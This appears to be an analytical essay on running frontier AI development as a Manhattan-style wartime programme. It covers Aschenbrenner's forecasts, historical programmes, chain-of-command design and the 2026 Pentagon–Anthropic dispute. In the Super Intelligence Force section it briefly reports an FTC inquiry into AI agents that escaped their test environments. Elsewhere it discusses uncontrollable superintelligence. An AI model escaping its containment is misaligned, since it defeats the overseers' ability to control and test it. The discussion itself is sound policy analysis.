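# Running AI development like a wartime programme: command, trade-offs and decisions under pressure

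## What a wartime AI programme would be, and how well the comparison fits

A wartime programme is a large, urgent effort to build something, in which speed and security take priority over cost and normal procedure. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2024, some writers and officials have argued that the final stage of work towards very powerful AI will need such a programme, or will turn into one whether or not anyone plans it.

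Private companies do that work today. The few that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. The argument for a wartime programme starts from the possibility that one of them gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Many who expect this also expect an intelligence explosion on the way, a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress accelerates sharply. They worry about alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even in situations they did not foresee. They also worry about the lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. These worries conflict because a developer that stops to check its alignment work uses up some of its lead.

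A chain of command is a hierarchy in which each person takes orders from, and reports to, the person above. At the top are the chief executive and the board in a company, and the President in the American armed forces. Much of the dispute is about whether company leaders or the President should make the final decisions about superintelligence.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an alignment team at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a wartime AI programme in June 2024, in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that superintelligence would probably make the whole existing US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He argues that a government that understood this would not leave the technology with a startup. In his view, no private company can keep out a determined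 Chinese intelligence service, competition pushes companies to race, and their internal controls are so weak that a single unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. He adds that their special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back days later.

Aschenbrenner allows that regulation might be a suitable alternative if AI develops slowly, but he expects an intelligence explosion to be "more like fighting a war". The situation would change every week, people would make life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous data, and neither the problems nor their solutions would be clear beforehand.

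In Aschenbrenner's example, the people in charge have some alignment measurements that look ambiguous, and they no longer really understand what is going on. The next generation of the system might be fine, or it might go wrong. They could delay the next training run by three months to gain confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them has in effect a copy) and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner does not say what they should do. He wants a chain of command serious enough to make such trade-offs, and he doubts that rival companies could make them at all, since no company can safely give up three months of its lead unless the others wait too.

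The chapter forecasts something looser than the nationalisation plan critics often take it for. Aschenbrenner expects a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and government, which the companies would join more or less "voluntarily". Congress would fund it with trillions of dollars. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and allied democracies would form a coalition around the effort. Once the danger had passed, private companies would be free to develop civilian uses. He notes in a footnote that this would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors make components for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

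He also insists that his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he does not really keep to this. One of the chapter's headings is "Why The Project is the only way", and he ends up calling a government project the only sane option available. A prediction and a recommendation need different evidence, since a government could take over AI and do it badly, or stay out when it would have done well.

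Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle the decisions he describes, and he expects the state to get involved late and clumsily, as it did with the bomb. The official committee set up in 1939 made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000, and in 1941 it ignored for months a British report that had concluded a bomb was coming. Aschenbrenner writes that almost no one has worked out how the project should be organised, what its checks and balances would be, or what a sane chain of command looks like. His one concrete suggestion is that its key officials should need Senate confirmation. The lack of a design is a large gap in his argument, which depends on the state having a better chain of command than a company has.

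### What had come true by December 2026

An official body took up the idea within months. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as a system at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" priority rating, a government ranking that determines which orders suppliers must fill first.

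The most useful commentary at the time was *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. It explained that a DX rating would put the government first in line for every chip, transformer and data centre it thought necessary, but would not let it seize private property. The writer also searched the Commission's nearly 800-page report and found no justification for the recommendation, and no mention of "AGI" or "Manhattan Project" outside it. The Commission had not said who would lead the programme, whether the companies would merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, or whether their many foreign researchers could stay. Aschenbrenner had left largely the same questions open five months earlier.

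The vocabulary caught on anyway. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China and little intention of regulating the industry. In the same month, February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the phrase as one sign that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over dozens of others.

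The institutions Aschenbrenner predicted had not appeared by 21 May 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's check of his forecasts against events up to that date, found no merger of AI companies, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The government had not invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industrial supply, for a national AI project. Export controls on AI chips had loosened, although he expected them to tighten. The closest matches to his predictions were the Genesis Mission and a growing business in defence contracts, including one of $200 million for Anthropic. The Genesis Mission, a presidential order of November 2025, borrowed the Manhattan Project's language and set the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI-assisted science. His technical forecasts, such as those on computing power and electricity, were much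 more accurate over the same period.

This did not change in the autumn of 2026. The White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported the Vice President's praise for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The administration's AI task force and the Pentagon's AI strategy, both from that year, left the frontier developers in private hands. Commentators still disagreed about state ownership. Adam Thierer had opposed it in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the end of October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*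 (Ackerman, 2026) demanded it, on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner's complaint about startups rests on the same premise.

Almost none of the political forecasts had come true by December 2026, but they had not failed either, since Aschenbrenner dated "some form" of government project to 2027 or 2028 and the researchers' move to a secure site to between late 2026 and 2028. The path he described, in which Washington grows frightened around 2026 or 2027 and hardens its policy step by step, looks weaker. The commentator argues that technical trends follow fairly regular processes while elections and coalitions do not, so a dated story works for technology but misleads about politics. That seems right to us on the record so far, and it is a reason to trust the remaining political forecasts less than his success with chips and power stations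 might suggest.

### Three programmes to compare it with

The Manhattan Project is one of three American programmes that come up repeatedly in this debate. The others are Apollo, which put people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed, which hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. The figures below for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a study for Congress. Those for Warp Speed come from *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office.

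| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build an atomic bomb, for fear that Germany was building one | Land Americans on the Moon and return them safely | Speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines |
| Dates | 1942–1946 | Fiscal years 1960–1973 | May 2020–December 2021 |
| Scale | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) | Agreements with six vaccine companies; more than 673 million doses by September 2021 |
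| In charge | Army Corps of Engineers | NASA, a civilian agency | Health and defence departments jointly |
| Customer | US government | US government | US government, buying for the public |
| End point | Japan's surrender in August 1945; handover to a civilian commission in 1946 | First landing in July 1969, last in December 1972 | Handover to the health department by 31 December 2021 |

In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project took 1 per cent of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2 per cent. Each amounted to about 0.4 per cent of the economy. Officials first estimated that the bomb would cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the final bill was about fifteen times as large.

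The AI debate mostly leaves out the federal energy research programme that Stine's study compares with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The programme began after the oil crisis of 1973, and President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". Over 35 years it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than either of the other two, and most observers judge it less successful. Stine gives two reasons, both of which are relevant to AI. First, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each turned a threat into one concrete goal, while energy policy had several goals that sometimes conflicted. Second, the government itself was going to use the bomb and the rocket, whereas energy technology had to sell to private buyers.

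### A finish line

Joseph Martin and Marta Halina, who work on the history and philosophy of science, made the first sustained objection to the comparison in 2019, well before the current boom. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* argues that the bomb was mainly an engineering achievement, because it drew on half a century of atomic and nuclear physics that was already available in 1942. The remaining engineering was very hard: separating the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one, making enough plutonium, and getting the plutonium to detonate. After the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, everyone on the project knew that it had worked. AI researchers in 2019, by contrast, did not understand the principles of intelligence and could not agree on what would count as having built a general intelligence.

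Part of this is now out of date. Martin and Halina also objected that no AI project had funding anywhere near the Manhattan Project's, which they put at about $30 billion, adjusted for inflation. OpenAI and its partners now plan to spend $500 billion on the Stargate data-centre project alone. Developers have also found scaling laws, regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it predicts, and these have made building a more capable system look much more like engineering than it did in 2019.

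The Trinity test showed its builders at once that the bomb worked and did what they wanted. AI development has no equivalent, because a highly capable system could pass every test of ability and still leave its developers unsure whether it was aligned. Aschenbrenner's example, in which commanders have measurements they cannot interpret, depends on this difference.

Aschenbrenner shifts between two comparisons. One is with fighting a war, where commanders make decisions with bad information against an opponent who reacts. The other is with building a weapon during a war, where managers direct a vast industrial effort towards a goal they can describe. The Manhattan Project is strong evidence about the second, but much weaker evidence about whether a government would make good decisions on ambiguous alignment results, because the project's managers mostly knew what success would look like.

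### A weapon, or something more like electricity

The government was the only customer for the bomb. AI companies already sell to businesses and the public, which puts AI closer to Stine's energy case. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which came later. Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the technology for the 707 airliner. In both cases military use came first, whereas AI is already in everyday civilian use. A government project would have to take charge of that existing technology or separate the most advanced work from the products that help pay for it.

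Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings victory simply by existing (*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). They expect a general-purpose technology, useful in countless fields, and think the country that spreads it best through its economy will win, not the one that invents it first. If so, a country that restricted the knowledge would hurt itself. Martin and Halina prefer the comparison with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal in private hands and came under regulation as it spread.

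If AI is like electricity, a state project no longer looks inevitable. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or computers, but the United States never put any of them under a Manhattan Project. It kept the industrial base open and guarded the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. It could likewise guard secret data and military software built on commercial models. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a sufficiently capable model, unlike electricity, leaves no last step to guard. If the model can design the weapon, find the weakness in an enemy's network and direct the attack, anyone who copies the weights has most of the military capability. The disagreement therefore depends on how much extra work it takes to adapt a general model for military use, and whether a lead of months would be decisive before rivals caught up.

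AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments can guard both. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* contrasts this with AI, where weights can be copied endlessly once stolen and methods spread through published papers. Its main example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of a few months before. Aschenbrenner would say that leaks are why the state has to step in. State control works against theft, but it does much less to stop a rival who reproduces the result from published papers.

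Chessen and Martell would instead model the programme on Apollo, making it public, civilian-led and a source of technology for industry as well as the armed forces. They fear that a secret military programme would concentrate power and destroy public trust. They cite nuclear power, which people still associate with the bomb although, by their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. The worry about trust seems well founded, but Apollo is an odd organisational model for their purpose. It belongs with the Manhattan Project by Stine's tests, since it had one customer and one goal that anyone could check. Their programme has seven objectives, including adoption by small businesses, safety research, a national data infrastructure, more energy and careful diplomacy with China, which makes it look a lot like the energy programme of the 1970s.

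Operation Warp Speed may be the closest match to what Aschenbrenner actually predicted. Private companies developed the vaccines while the government funded and coordinated the work and bought the doses. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the programme backed candidates that worked in different ways. But it also had a defined goal, and a body outside the programme, the Food and Drug Administration, judged whether a vaccine had met it by deciding whether its likely benefits outweighed its risks. No body has comparable authority or an agreed test for superintelligence.

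### Who would hold the power

Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy helps show how dangerous it is that the head of a frontier developer can decide alone whether to release a model that others could use to harm millions of people. But her account of nuclear command complicates his argument, because an American President can also order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere on Earth. She cites polling showing that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit it. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Moving superintelligence into a chain of command modelled on the nuclear one would change who makes the decisions, but might still leave them to one person.

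Aschenbrenner defends state control by arguing that a President is checked by courts, Congress, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, institutions that have held for two centuries, while a company's chief executive faces much weaker checks. This is probably his strongest argument for the state, but it supports a project that keeps those institutions involved, and the Manhattan Project did not. Stine recounts that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and that in 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively a blank cheque for work they knew nothing about. Aschenbrenner says this should not happen again, but it was part of how the Manhattan Project moved so fast.

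All of this also assumes that the AI obeys whoever commands it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out how much of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his optimism about alignment. A government project gives engineers more time and resources, which may be all they need to solve the problem. If it isn't, the project gives an army in a hurry a system that no one can control. Aschenbrenner can answer that a company in a hurry would be no safer. That is true, but it supports slowing down as much as it supports a government project.

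### An enemy and an end

The Manhattan Project had a declared enemy. The German bomb programme was nowhere near a working weapon, but the Allies did not know that, and their fear of it drove the work. Apollo shows that a rival can replace an enemy, at least as a source of money and enthusiasm. China was harder to classify in 2026. President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Governments do not usually sell an enemy the main input to their own programme, but less than a year earlier he had announced that the American company Nvidia could sell China some of its advanced AI chips, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

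Aschenbrenner thinks that even without a declared war, the discovery that Chinese spies had got inside American AI companies could be enough to make the government act. But Roosevelt could keep the bomb secret partly because, as Stine observes, he could count on public support for the war it was part of. A peacetime AI programme would have to win that support itself. Calling it a Manhattan Project might also make the threat worse. Chessen and Martell think the label could provoke the arms race the programme is supposed to win, against China, which is good at building power stations and other huge projects quickly.

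All three historical programmes stopped. An April 2021 agreement between the two departments set a date for Warp Speed to end, but GAO found that the health department had no strategy for staffing the work it was about to inherit. Aschenbrenner's project would wind down "once the initial peril has passed", but he offers no test for when that would be. Several of the jobs he gives it have no natural end: enforcing a worldwide ban on rival superintelligence projects, remaking the armed forces, and shutting down other people's rogue systems.

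The bomb also left much unresolved in 1946. Martin and Halina think AI resembles the Manhattan Project only in that making the technology work is just part of succeeding. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and warned that it could start an arms race and that international control would be difficult. They foresaw much of what happened over the next forty years but had almost no influence on the people making the decisions.

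## Chain of command: who decides what

Aschenbrenner called for a chain of command but never designed it. The Manhattan Project took three years to establish one that worked, and its first chain of command failed mostly because it had no power.

### From a committee to a commander

In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, after Albert Einstein warned him in a letter that an atomic bomb might be possible. Lyman Briggs, the physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and an Army and a Navy ordnance officer sat with him. All three had other full-time jobs. The committee had no laboratory, hardly any money and no instructions to build anything. Fermi waited so long for his $6,000 partly because the committee had to get the Army and Navy to pay. When the British report arrived in 1941, Briggs locked it in his safe without showing it to the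 committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he came over from Britain that August.

Some of the early caution was reasonable. Until 1940, most physicists who had considered a bomb thought it would need tonnes of uranium, if it could work at all. Then two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough. The committee's mistake was reacting so slowly to the better evidence.

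Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran wartime research for the White House, brought the committee into his own organisation and then went straight to the President. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told him to speed up the research but to come back to him before building any plants. Roosevelt also restricted policy on the bomb to six people: himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant.

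The Army took over construction in the summer of 1942, and its first officer in charge made slow progress. In September it gave the job to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves approved the purchase of the Tennessee site that became Oak Ridge, a purchase his predecessor had put off for most of the summer. According to Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Stimson then proposed a supervising committee of seven or nine people. Groves objected that a committee that large would cause delays, and he got a Military Policy Committee of three.

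| Level | Who | Could decide alone | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Roosevelt, then Truman | Whether to build the bomb and whether to use it | A 1943 agreement required Britain's consent to use |
| Top policy group | Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush, Conant | Nothing as a group; it advised the President | Every major commitment went to the President |
| Military Policy Committee | Bush (Conant as his alternate), a general and an admiral | Major plans, such as which methods of separating uranium to build at full scale | The President approved the overall scale and cost |
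| Commander | Groves | Sites, contractors, senior appointments, security | The committee reviewed his main plans; Stimson could overrule him on targets |
| Site heads | Oppenheimer at Los Alamos; Army engineers and company managers at Oak Ridge and Hanford | How to organise and carry out the technical work | Groves set each site's purpose and deadlines |

Groves could do a great deal without asking. In July 1943 Army security officers were still refusing to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, because of his past links with Communists. Groves considered Oppenheimer essential and ordered them to clear him at once, whatever information they had about him. But Groves was overruled in 1945, when he wanted Kyoto on the target list. Stimson removed it, Groves kept arguing, and Truman backed Stimson.

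Oppenheimer had similar freedom one level down. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that the simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium from the Hanford reactors. Groves and Conant agreed that the laboratory had to drop that design. Oppenheimer then rearranged the laboratory's divisions and reassigned its people himself within weeks.

### One superior and a stated purpose

Unity of command is the rule that each person and task is under one superior. It prevents contradictory orders and makes it clear who is responsible. Los Alamos did not follow it strictly, because Oppenheimer ran the science while an Army officer ran the post, and each reported separately to Groves. Only Groves could settle a dispute between them.

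The rule also means that one person's mistakes and blind spots affect the whole programme. Groves's responsibilities kept growing because Marshall preferred giving him new tasks to telling more people the secret. By 1945 he was building the bomb, directing intelligence work on the German programme and overseeing the choice of targets. An officer whose job is to finish a weapon is badly placed to ask whether it is still needed, and Groves's own investigators had found strong evidence in late 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb.

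Armies soften unity of command by having commanders explain an operation's purpose and intended result, then leaving the method to subordinates. Subordinates may depart from the plan if circumstances change and the purpose requires it. The US Army calls this mission command, and its roots are in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. According to the Army's 2019 manual, it depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. The people closest to a problem can then act at once, even when they have lost contact with headquarters. But their decisions may conflict, and the commander may hear about a risk only after someone has taken it.

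Oppenheimer could work this way because a physicist could tell without asking Groves whether a change brought a working bomb closer. An order to build an aligned superintelligence before China builds one is much harder to delegate, because speed and alignment conflict and there is no agreed test for alignment. A team leader who skips a month of alignment checks to save time is making a policy decision, even if it looks like a choice of method. Such decisions would have to go up the chain, so the people at the top would face the most questions, and the hardest ones, while having the least first-hand knowledge of the system.

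### How many people should have to agree

A chain of command also determines how many people must approve something before it happens. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, in which a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, with a "polyarchy", in which any one reviewer can approve it.

Suppose two reviewers judge proposals independently, and each approves 90 per cent of good ones and 20 per cent of bad ones. If both must approve, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of good proposals pass, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of bad ones. If either can approve a proposal alone, it fails only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 per cent of good proposals pass, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent of bad ones.

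Which rule is better depends on the stakes. Moving from "both" to "either" lets through another 18 per cent of the good proposals and another 32 per cent of the bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, the change is worthwhile only when the benefit of a good proposal is more than about 1.8 times the harm of a bad one (32 divided by 18). Candidate vaccines and bomb designs can easily meet that condition, since a failed candidate mostly wastes money, but a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system probably cannot.

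A single reviewer with the same judgement passes 90 per cent and 20 per cent, which is between the results of the two rules. On these numbers, one of the two-person rules always does at least as well as a lone decision-maker. The case for a single commander must therefore rest on speed, clear responsibility or unusually good judgement, and Groves had a strong claim to the first two.

All of this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, and in a wartime programme they probably would not. They read the same intelligence about the rival, face the same deadline and may report to the same person. Suppose one week in four is a crisis. In ordinary weeks neither reviewer passes any bad proposals, but in a crisis each passes 80 per cent of them. Each still approves 20 per cent of bad proposals overall, but a rule requiring both approvals now lets through 16 per cent instead of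 4. During a crisis it lets through 64 per cent, so the second approval gives very little protection when it matters.

Felipe Csaszar, who studies business strategy, tested the basic prediction in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012). He examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds and used descriptions from the research firm Morningstar to work out how many managers in each fund had to agree. As the model predicts, funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones.

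This is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but much weaker evidence about its size in an AI project. The funds had chosen their own structures, and they made many small decisions that market results soon showed to be right or wrong. An AI project would make a few very large decisions, and its leaders might not know for a long time whether they had been right.

### The Pentagon's version

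The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, has adopted much of the wartime model for its use of AI. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth created seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader. They range from AI agents that help plan battles to AI tools for office work. The projects must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, and had six months to give users a first version. Otherwise, Hegseth prefers competition between small teams to central planning. Giving one named leader a deadline and a free choice of method is close to mission command.

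Hegseth also made it harder to refuse requests and enforce requirements. Anyone in the department who refuses a data request from its chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The under secretary also convenes a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute and send other obstacles up for immediate resolution. Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" in a speech at SpaceX, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He counted testing and evaluation among the barriers, along with contracting and restrictions on sharing data.

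In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, many of these requirements add a second reviewer, such as a tester or security official who must agree before a project leader can deploy something. The board can waive that second approval. Some of the rules it waives will be pointless, and a department that takes years to approve software has good reason to want such a board. But the under secretary who convenes it also receives the projects' monthly progress reports, so the same office presses for speed and decides which checks can go. Hegseth's memorandum sets no stricter test for waiving safety checks than for waiving other rules, and it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

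This chain of command covers people who use AI. Groves also commanded the people who built his weapon, under contracts that gave them no say in its use. Hegseth wants the AI companies' newest models within 30 days of public release, but the companies train those models and set the terms of sale.

### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth tried to close that gap through contracts. His memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that a supplier could not forbid any use the law allowed. This led to open conflict with Anthropic within two months.

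Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

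Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may choose another supplier, but may not punish Anthropic by telling military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

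On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation then under way. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026).

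On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision was in force when the appeals court ruled, so one designation of Anthropic was unlawful while a parallel one remained in effect.

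The dispute is partly about whether an AI supplier belongs in the chain of command. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford and had no say over targets. Unlike a reactor builder, an AI company can build rules into its product that make it refuse certain tasks, which in effect gives the company a second vote on those uses. Under Anthropic's terms, the two uses it prohibited needed approval from both the government and the company. Under "any lawful use", they need only the government's. A defender of Hegseth can say that nobody elected Amodei, and that a commander has to know in advance whether a tool will work. Anthropic's side can say that a second approval is most valuable for these two uses because they are among the most dangerous a government could make of AI.

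Neither ruling gives the government the power to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon can exclude a company, but it then loses access to one of the few frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers compulsion, a stronger option, in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a report on how a government-run AI project could be made safer. She notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, seems to let a President control who gets scarce computing power and compel companies to accept defence contracts. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

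### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the creation of the White House's own AI body, the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him on its task, which is to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It is also meant to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

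Reports differ on who leads it, but the same four central figures appear in them: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Accounts of their roles differ as follows.

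- Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, has Clayton leading and the other three as members.
- Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, has Clayton and Ferguson in charge. He lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and the investor David Sacks as further members.
- Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, has all four leading it.
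- Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls Kupor a co-chair and Clayton the new "AI czar".

Clayton leads or co-leads the force in every version, and later coverage refers to "chairs" in the plural, so we think shared leadership, with Clayton as the senior figure, is most likely. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan points out that it has no budget and no legal authority.

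The task force first met on 15 October and adopted a charter. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: to computer systems and critical infrastructure, from biology and other dual-use research, and over who controls models and is accountable for them. On 3 December, its chairs and six companies set deadlines under September's voluntary accord, including one for hiring outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

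On paper, the force looks more like the Uranium Committee than Groves's command, because its leaders have other full-time jobs and it mainly gives advice. But these officials have power of their own, which Briggs did not. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Michael convenes the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. Ferguson can investigate companies and is already doing so. Stan reports an FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. A company dealing with the force therefore has Ferguson as both partner and investigator, the kind of confusion of roles that unity of command is meant to prevent.

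The members also disagree about policy. Curi describes two camps. One, around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles, has encouraged some oversight. The other, including Sacks and Michael, distrusts anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told her there was "no daylight" between the President and anyone else on the need to win. He also suggested the force might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Disagreement at the top may be useful while the government is still deciding its policy. In a crisis, either Trump would have to settle each dispute himself or the camps would act separately.

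### Launching a missile and releasing a model

The President's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint. The order of 25 July 1945 told the air force to drop the first bomb and then further ones as soon as they were ready, with no new decision from the top. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman then forbade anyone to use it without his express authority. Later, once missiles could arrive within half an hour, the arrangement came to mean mainly that one person could start a nuclear war very quickly.

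The heads of frontier developers have similar freedom in releasing their models. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order explicitly creates no licence or approval requirement. The Commerce Department runs the reviews, and Curi's sources said it had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

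Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the order as a sign of a more custodial attitude in Washington, but the order still leaves the decision with the company. The company also made the decision in the best-known case of restraint, when Anthropic kept its model Mythos from the public over safety concerns. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), this helped push the White House towards acting as a gatekeeper.

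A chief executive has less power than a President in some ways. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though not one whose weights it has published.

The more important difference is that the United States has one President but several frontier developers. Suppose five companies each have a model too dangerous to release, and each chief executive has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

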